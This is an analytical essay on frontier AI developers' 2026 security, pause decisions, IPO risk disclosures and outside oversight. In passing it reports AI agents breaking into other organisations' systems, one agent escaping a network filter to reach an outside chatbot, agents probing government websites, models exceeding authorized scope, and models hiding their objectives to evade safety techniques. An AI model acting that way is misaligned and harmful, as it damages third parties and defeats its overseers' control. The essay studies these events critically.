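Anthropic announced stronger protections for its weights in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It said these included more than 100 security controls, such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights. The standard it adopted, ASL-3, is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most employees from stealing weights. It doesn't cover states that specifically target Anthropic, or "sophisticated insiders", defined as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can ask for more access.

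Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is close to SL3 on RAND's scale, except that it excludes the employees best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic doesn't claim it could prevent a theft by one of them. The exclusion is honest, but customers who hear that a model has "ASL-3 security" may not know about it. It is also less clear how the standard applies to the staff of cloud companies, whose data centers store working copies of Claude.

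Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework refers to RAND's levels, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give substantial help with cyberattacks and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so we can't infer from them what level Google has reached. In its reply to Reuters, OpenAI described some of its controls but didn't claim a level on RAND's scale.

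Outside reviewers have trouble checking such claims. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, works mainly from public documents and companies' questionnaire answers. These can show whether a company has a policy but not whether an employee can get around it. To check an SL3 claim, hired testers would need an ordinary engineer's account and several months.

### How limits on outgoing data slow a thief

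Model weights are very large compared with the text a model produces, so a developer can limit how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights, and stealing the whole file would then take a long time. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to do this.

At 100 megabits a second, a common speed for a home connection, a thief needs about 22 hours to send a terabyte of data. That could fit into a weekend when few people are watching. At 1 megabit a second, the transfer takes about 93 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice a steady stream of data to an unfamiliar address.

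Legitimate traffic can fit within a fairly low bandwidth limit. A token of text takes up around four bytes, so 1 megabit a second can carry about 30,000 tokens a second, enough to serve about 600 customers at once if each receives 50 tokens a second. A large data center needs to send out much more, so it needs either a higher limit or many limited connections. If it uses many connections, the developer must also watch the total, because 100 connections at 1 megabit a second each would again let the file out in 22 hours.

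A thief can also shrink the file by storing each weight in four bits instead of 16. This makes the model somewhat worse but reduces the file to a quarter of its size, which cuts the 93 days to 23.

A limit on outbound network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a storage drive, or an administrator from raising the limit or exempting a connection. Developers also have legitimate reasons to send whole models to new data centers, and an insider could hide a theft among these transfers or redirect one. To guard against these risks, developers need locked rooms, two-person approval and records that administrators can't alter.

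No practical limit on outbound data would stop the theft of small secrets. At 100 kilobytes a page, Ding's 2,000 pages would come to 200 megabytes, which he could have sent in less than half an hour even at 1 megabit a second. A recording of a meeting or a page describing a better training method is smaller still. The limit also doesn't affect a rival that distills a model through the API, because the rival collects only ordinary answers.

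### Anthropic's delay before training a new model

Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had delayed pre-training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect model weights and other intellectual property from theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training. Delaying the start of a run is a little different from stopping one already under way, though some headlines said that Anthropic had paused or halted training.

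It makes sense to improve security before training begins. Developers regularly save copies of the unfinished weights during training in case a computer fails, so there is soon more to steal. A model that has only been through pre-training also hasn't yet learned to refuse dangerous requests, so a thief wouldn't have to remove that behavior first.

Anthropic warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause* (2026). Anthropic had about $70 billion in commitments due within a year, mostly for computing, or nearly $6 billion a month. If a tenth of the capacity covered by those commitments had stood idle for a month, Anthropic would have wasted almost $600 million. But the pause may have cost much less, because Anthropic could have used the chips for other research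 or to serve customers.

The delay is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than a general promise about security, because a fast-growing developer has little time to spare. A company can also face legal trouble for a false statement in a prospectus. But the delay shows only that Anthropic considered its earlier protection inadequate for this model, not that the new protection is good enough.

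### What secrecy costs a research company

Compartments, which let employees see only what they need for their own work, slow research. If 2,000 researchers each lose 15 minutes a day asking for access and waiting for approval, that adds up to 500 hours a day, the work of more than 60 people. Compartments may do more harm by keeping researchers from reading other teams' results. A researcher may then repeat an experiment that has already failed, or never notice that a method from one project would solve a problem in another.

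The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on the o1 model had to check that colleagues were in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep an open research culture to attract researchers, many of whom come from universities and are used to discussing their work freely. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that competition is so intense that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

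Restricting information to separate teams can also keep people from learning about dangers they should know about. At OpenAI, some staff knew about the test agents' message board, but others still restarted the tests in July. Stricter barriers between teams would make that kind of failure more likely. They would also make it harder for employees to discover carelessness and complain about it, as OpenAI employees did to the company's board.

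Compartments help mainly by reducing the number of people who have the chance to steal. If 2,000 people can copy a secret and each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 33%. If only 40 people can copy it, the chance is less than 1%. If the company instead lets all 2,000 keep access but vets them well enough to halve each person's risk, the chance falls only to about 18%. The real odds are unknown, but limiting access will usually help more than vetting unless the vetting is extremely accurate.

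Vetting can also lead a developer to reject good candidates. Many leading AI researchers in the United States were born abroad, and a developer that avoided applicants from China or Saudi Arabia would turn away many honest people and still occasionally hire someone dishonest. A single check at hiring also misses people who change later. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began stealing three years later, when a Chinese startup was recruiting him, so even a perfect background check in 2019 might have found nothing. Continued monitoring could catch such a person, but employees may resent it, particularly if it falls mostly on foreigners.

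The case for strict access limits is strongest for the weights themselves. Most researchers can run experiments on a model without being able to copy it, just as a customer can use Claude through the API. Requiring a second person's approval slows down the engineers who need direct access, but they are a small part of the staff. The harm from a theft would also fall largely on people outside the company, who have no say in how fast it works. It is hard to defend letting thousands of employees copy the weights to save a few engineers some time.

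A developer has to be more selective about restricting access to code and research notes. Restricting all of it would slow a lot of harmless work, and it wouldn't keep out an insider who has good reason to be on a sensitive project. The developer could restrict details of its security systems and the few methods that give it a large advantage, and leave most other research open to staff. It would also have to apply these limits to its internal AI tools, so that an employee who can't open a document can't have a chatbot summarize it.

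## What developers tell investors and when they pause

Anthropic disclosed the delay to its pre-training run in its prospectus. It had given the regulator a confidential draft on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026), and it published the full version, Form S-1, on 26 October. It used 93 of the 335 pages (about 28%) to describe risks. SpaceX, which went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages (about 15%), according to Boston 25 News.

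### The risks Anthropic listed

Anthropic warned investors that people could use its models to develop weapons, write malware, commit fraud and attack infrastructure. It pointed out that attackers had already used AI in high-profile break-ins, and cited the 2025 Claude Code campaign. It added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm. It also warned that state hackers or its own employees could steal its models and its users' data.

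The warnings about safeguards are more revealing because they concern how well Anthropic can judge its own models. The company makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and can't guarantee that it will recognize every ability it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic also admits its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company's ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

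Claude also does a growing share of Anthropic's coding and safety research. A model that misbehaved in this work could weaken the research meant to catch such misbehavior, or give later models a flaw that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", as quoted by CBS News.

Anthropic told investors that an AI catastrophe might cost more than the whole insurance industry could cover. A serious incident at another developer could also hurt Anthropic, since it might bring a public backlash and new regulation for all AI developers.

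Delay is a risk for investors too, and we can roughly estimate its cost from Anthropic's revenue. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) reports that annualized revenue rose from $71 billion to $81 billion in October. If it kept growing by $10 billion a month, and a late model pushed all of that growth back by one month, revenue would be about $0.8 billion a month lower than planned, or $10 billion over a year. This estimate is high because much of the growth would come from models already on sale.

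Anthropic has little operating profit to absorb such a loss. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026). But it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a month's delay much more easily than most companies.

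### What a list of risks proves

American securities law requires a company to describe the main risks of buying its shares in the registration statement it files before selling them to the public. If the statement says something false or leaves something out, and the error is important to investors, people who bought the shares can sue to recover their losses. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors, the executives who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they checked the facts with reasonable care.

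This gives lawyers a good reason to include everything, since adding a warning takes only a paragraph and omitting one could cost billions of dollars. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. Anthropic's list is unusually long, but we can't infer from its length how likely any of the risks are.

The State of AI, a news site, argued before the filing that it would make Anthropic's warnings about existential risk more serious, because the company's officers and directors would have to sign them. For the previous five years, it said, such warnings had done the company little harm and had helped it look responsible. The argument is only partly right, because the law punishes false reassurance much more than exaggerated alarm, and Anthropic is unlikely to be sued for overstating the danger of its models.

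The best evidence in the prospectus is therefore what Anthropic reports as fact, such as the training delay and the break-ins by its own models. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing these events, and it had a legal reason to disclose them, since American courts have found that a company can mislead investors by calling something a possibility after it has happened.

A warning that something "could" happen is much weaker evidence. It shows that the company's lawyers thought the risk worth naming, but not that its managers expect it or that it is large. Dario Amodei's estimate is better evidence of what he believes. According to Nolan, he has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, though this is one person's judgment rather than a measurement.

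### Whether Anthropic understates the danger

Mowshowitz thinks the warnings are too mild. He writes that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats problems with its models' goals mostly as ordinary technical difficulties. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it downplays its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

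A company can play down danger even in 93 pages of warnings by listing very different risks side by side. Anthropic also warns about local opposition to data centers, which might cost investors money but doesn't threaten lives. If Mowshowitz is right about the company's willingness to pay for safety, shareholders may be surprised when it gives up sales for that reason.

Anthropic presents the share sale as a step toward reducing the risks of AI. In a letter to future shareholders, its founders said they started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) interprets the prospectus as suggesting that Anthropic is the company best placed to deal with those dangers. The argument is roughly that somebody will build very powerful AI anyway, and that a careful company that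 also leads commercially can study the strongest models, influence governments and set an example for its rivals.

The evidence that OpenAI follows Anthropic's example is mixed. OpenAI restricted Astra's cyber abilities five months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. In September, Sam Altman promised to match Anthropic's offer to let outside evaluators work inside the company, according to the news agency ANI. But OpenAI didn't copy Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable, a rule that was driving customers away. Anthropic's example seems to have had the least influence when following it would have meant lost sales.

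The argument also has a problem, because a company that has to stay in the lead to do good always has a reason not to stop. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race to build more autonomous AI, even though it admits that safety may not keep up. Some safety advocates reject the company's reasoning completely. On the day of the listing, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic in September, protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

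### Who could make Anthropic stop

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors put safety ahead of profit. They have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, can elect most of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters put to shareholders.

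This arrangement makes it hard for impatient investors to force a release, but it doesn't make the company pause. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and he considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue if directors strike the balance badly, so a company whose computers Claude has broken into can't sue on those grounds.

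The share sale has given Anthropic many more owners to satisfy. The regulator cleared the registration on 18 November (CIOL, 2026, *Anthropic Prices IPO at $83 Ahead of Nasdaq Debut*). Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and raised $81.3 billion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). The total later rose to $93.5 billion when the banks used their option to buy extra shares.

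Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed that day at about $97, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). By 24 November they had fallen below $83, according to headlines collected in finanzen.at's *Circle Your Calendars* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening price had lost more than a quarter of their money in five days. These investors can't outvote the founders, but employees also own shares, and a low price makes it harder to recruit people and raise more money.

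### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic's main written rules on dangerous models are in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the original 2023 version, the company would have to stop training stronger models if its safety measures fell behind their abilities. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical commentary, points out that this duty was only implicit, and that Anthropic had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Employees nevertheless took it seriously. One critic says staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

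Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic instead promised to publish plans for improving safety, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

Anthropic reasoned that one developer can't solve the problem alone. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) summarizes the company's view that some future protections may be difficult or impossible without industry-wide action. If a careful company stops and others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that stopped will have less influence over what happens next.

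This makes sense for a pause of a year or two, but is less convincing for one of a few weeks. Anthropic later held back training a new model for more than a month, though no rule required it to, and was still strong enough to carry out the largest share sale ever. It could presumably have kept a promise to make short pauses.

A promise to pause only when significantly ahead is weakest in a close race. If two developers are level and each is worried about its next model, the promise doesn't require either to stop, even if both would prefer to. Whether a lead is significant is also a matter of judgment, so outsiders have little to check.

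Several critics attribute the change to money. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic had the pledge when it was worth $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. But Anthropic's value was rising the whole time, so any change would have come at a higher valuation than before. The dates fit both the critics' explanation and Anthropic's, because its rivals and their models were getting stronger during the same years.

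The policy had been getting looser for some time. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with more general descriptions, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes a critic's claim that Anthropic had also removed commitments to plan for pauses and to protect strongly against insiders, without openly admitting it. This history is a better argument against relying on the policy than the valuations are, because a company that writes its own rules can change them when they become expensive.

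### What OpenAI and Google promise

OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model that reaches the "High" level of danger. A "Critical" model also needs safeguards during development, and OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has worked out what they should be. As written, this commitment is now firmer than Anthropic's policy because it doesn't depend on which developer is ahead.

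But OpenAI has its own exception, which lets it lower its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It says it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the decision publicly, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. These conditions would at least make a change visible. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face break-in, so the details may change.

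Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could do severe harm without extra protection. When a model reaches one, Google has to write a safety case arguing that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a company body has to approve it before general release. The framework doesn't set out an automatic pause in training. Google also warns that whether it adopts the protections may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones.

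All three companies have therefore made some of their promises depend on what their competitors do. Each exception is understandable by itself, but together they mean that one careless release could lead all three to loosen their rules, which each company says it wants to avoid.

### The pauses of August and September 2026

The companies stopped some work in 2026, mostly after their agents had caused trouble. OpenAI warned on 7 August that it couldn't rule out a Critical cyber ability in Astra, and paused the internal work on it that didn't meet stricter controls, according to Reuters. The other pauses followed within about seven weeks.

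| What stopped | Trigger | Length | What continued | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Hugging Face break-in | Two weeks | Sales of existing models | None |
| OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Same period of security work | Until 28 August | Other training, once the two weeks were over | None |
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Followed break-ins by its test agents | Several weeks for the environments | Model releases | None |
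| OpenAI's remaining training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | An agent's escape on 20 September, or earlier probing of government websites | No end date given | Apparently, sales of existing models | None |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope | October release canceled | Sales of GPT-6 Astra | None |

News agencies reported different triggers for OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. Both incidents could have contributed.

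OpenAI's August pauses ended quickly, and it began releasing Astra on 3 September. It is harder to tell when the September pause ended. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra against attempts to extract hidden reasoning, so it must have resumed at least some evaluation of its strongest models, but this doesn't show when training restarted or whether all of it did. GPT-6.2 seems to have replaced the canceled GPT-6.1.

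Anthropic described its pauses on 31 August and released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. Opus 5.5 followed three weeks later. These releases show that the pauses didn't stop Anthropic from selling new models. They don't prove that the riskier training environments were running again, because Anthropic could have finished most of the training earlier.

No company has published what any of these pauses cost. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, which included the August pauses and the first days of the September pause. But a model that OpenAI didn't train in August wouldn't have earned much by the end of September, so most of any loss would appear later.

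Canceling GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the most expensive decision, because OpenAI had already trained the model and was close to selling it. The cancellation is also the clearest case of a developer giving up a product because of the model's behavior. By comparison, the August pauses mainly let OpenAI repair its own test systems, which it badly needed to do anyway.

Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Altman also said OpenAI had delayed its own share sale to address safety concerns. That could be true, but investors had also become nervous about AI companies, and OpenAI could still raise money privately. The Paypers reports that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and might list in 2027.

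### Why a developer may delay too little

A developer that delays a model loses sales for certain and avoids an incident only perhaps. If the incident happens, other people may bear most of the damage. A simple comparison shows why this matters. Delay makes financial sense for the developer if

r × D > C

where r is how much the delay lowers the probability of an incident, D is what the incident would cost the developer, and C is the profit it loses by waiting. To include everyone else, we add O, the harm to outsiders:

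r × (D + O) > C

Suppose delaying a release by a month costs a developer $0.8 billion and lowers the chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. The incident would cost the developer $10 billion and outsiders $50 billion. The delay saves the developer only $0.2 billion on average (0.02 × 10), so the developer releases the model. But the delay would save the developer and outsiders a combined $1.2 billion on average (0.02 × 60), which is more than the $0.8 billion it costs.

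These numbers are invented, and the second formula leaves out some effects of a delay. If customers buy from a rival during the delay, the developer loses the sale but society still gets some of its value, so the delay hurts society less than it hurts the developer. But a hospital that needed the model to find flaws in its software would be less safe in the meantime. And if the rival is careless, sending it more customers could increase the risk.

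The comparison also explains why Amodei wants developers to slow down together. In his September essay, quoted by Moran, he wrote that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". If every developer waits, none loses customers to the others, so C becomes much smaller. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't slow down on its own. It will accept outside evaluators, but wants any limit on speed to cover the whole industry.

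A shortage of chips can make a training pause cheaper. Rolfes, an analyst, says in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that without enough computing, Anthropic has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy more expensive capacity. When customers are waiting, the company can use the chips freed by a pause to serve them.

### What pushes the other way

Customers, reputation, lawsuits and insurance should all make incidents more expensive for the developer. In practice, each does so only in part.

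Customers care about their own security, so they reward a developer for protecting their data and building agents that don't delete their files. They have less reason to pay for the safety of strangers. The dispute over Fable's retention terms shows that they can even oppose measures that protect others, since many wanted less monitoring. Customers can also punish a company for its caution. Anthropic warned that its fight with the Pentagon might lead some customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan.

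The incidents of 2026 don't seem to have damaged OpenAI's or Anthropic's reputation much. OpenAI's revenue grew strongly in the quarter of the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic told investors that its models had broken into other organizations, and demand for its shares was still several times the supply. But these incidents did limited harm, and customers would probably react very differently if an agent shut down a hospital.

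Competitors bear part of the damage to reputation. If people blame "AI" for a disaster at one company, the others lose customers too. Each developer therefore has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, but less to gain from being careful itself.

Lawsuits could make developers pay for harm to outsiders. Advocacy groups are suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause a catastrophe, according to Moran. But a victim generally has to show who caused the harm and how. This is much harder when a criminal has used three companies' models and a stolen password than when a developer's own agents leave records of a break-in, as in the case behind California's suit against OpenAI.

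Insurance could also help, because an insurer that expects to pay for a developer's accidents will charge careless companies more and ask for better safeguards. But many insurers are avoiding the risk altogether. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude damage caused by AI from corporate policies.

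A developer without insurance has to pay for its own accidents, so it may be more careful. Insurance exclusions are worse for its customers and other victims. If an AI agent leaks a small company's records, the company may find that neither its insurance policy nor its contract with the developer covers the loss.

The incentive problem is therefore most serious for incidents that hurt people who aren't customers, can't easily sue and don't attract much attention. It is weaker for a catastrophe, which could destroy the developer too. But even then the company can lose only what it owns, and the harm to outsiders can exceed that. The pauses of 2026 are fairly consistent with these incentives. Developers sometimes pause, but usually after an incident has shown them the danger, and for weeks rather than months.

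### Which outside checks are binding

An outside check can help by revealing the danger or by creating consequences for companies that ignore it. Most of the measures announced in September only reveal the danger, and the companies can withdraw from them.

| Check | What it adds | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the developer | No, a company promise |
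| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework that the developer has to follow, and reports of some incidents | Yes |
| Illinois's audits | An independent examination of the developer's safety practices | Yes for covered developers, once in force |
| EU AI Act | Power to demand information, test models, restrict them and impose fines | Yes for models on the European market |

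Embedded evaluators could notice problems earlier than investigators who arrive after an incident. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI, weeks after the break-in. An evaluator working there in June could have asked why test agents were using a message board and told someone outside the team. This works only if evaluators can see the right records and publish what they find. As long as the developer decides what access they get, it can restrict that access when their work becomes inconvenient.

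Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September. President Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Including an outside auditor is still a useful idea. The value of any audit, under the accord or Illinois law, depends mostly on who chooses and pays the auditor, what the auditor may see, and whether a bad result has consequences. A developer could easily pass an audit that only checks whether it has a written policy.

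California's law makes some of a developer's promises enforceable. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the developer writes the framework and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic keeps its framework under the law separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaking that policy isn't automatically a violation. A law like this may also encourage companies to promise less. New York's RAISE Act will add duties for developers from January 2027.

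Now that its shares trade publicly, Anthropic has another legal duty that OpenAI doesn't. US rules generally require a listed company to report a serious break-in to its systems within four business days of deciding that investors would consider it important. This requirement would cover the theft of Claude's weights if Anthropic judged it important to investors, as it surely would. The requirement doesn't clearly cover Claude breaking into someone else's computers, because it concerns harm to the company's own systems and information.

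The European Union has the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test those models, require changes, and restrict a model on the European market or recall it. The delays the EU adopted in July affect other parts of its AI law, mainly the rules on high-risk uses.

The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, a fine in 2026 could reach nearly $140 million, based on 2025 revenue of about $4.6 billion. In 2027 the limit will be at least $1 billion, because the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. That is more than the $0.8 billion cost of a month's delay in the example above, so the risk of a fine could change a developer's decision, but probably only if the fine were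 likely. A recall could cost far more than a fine, because the developer would lose its European sales of the model while the order lasted.
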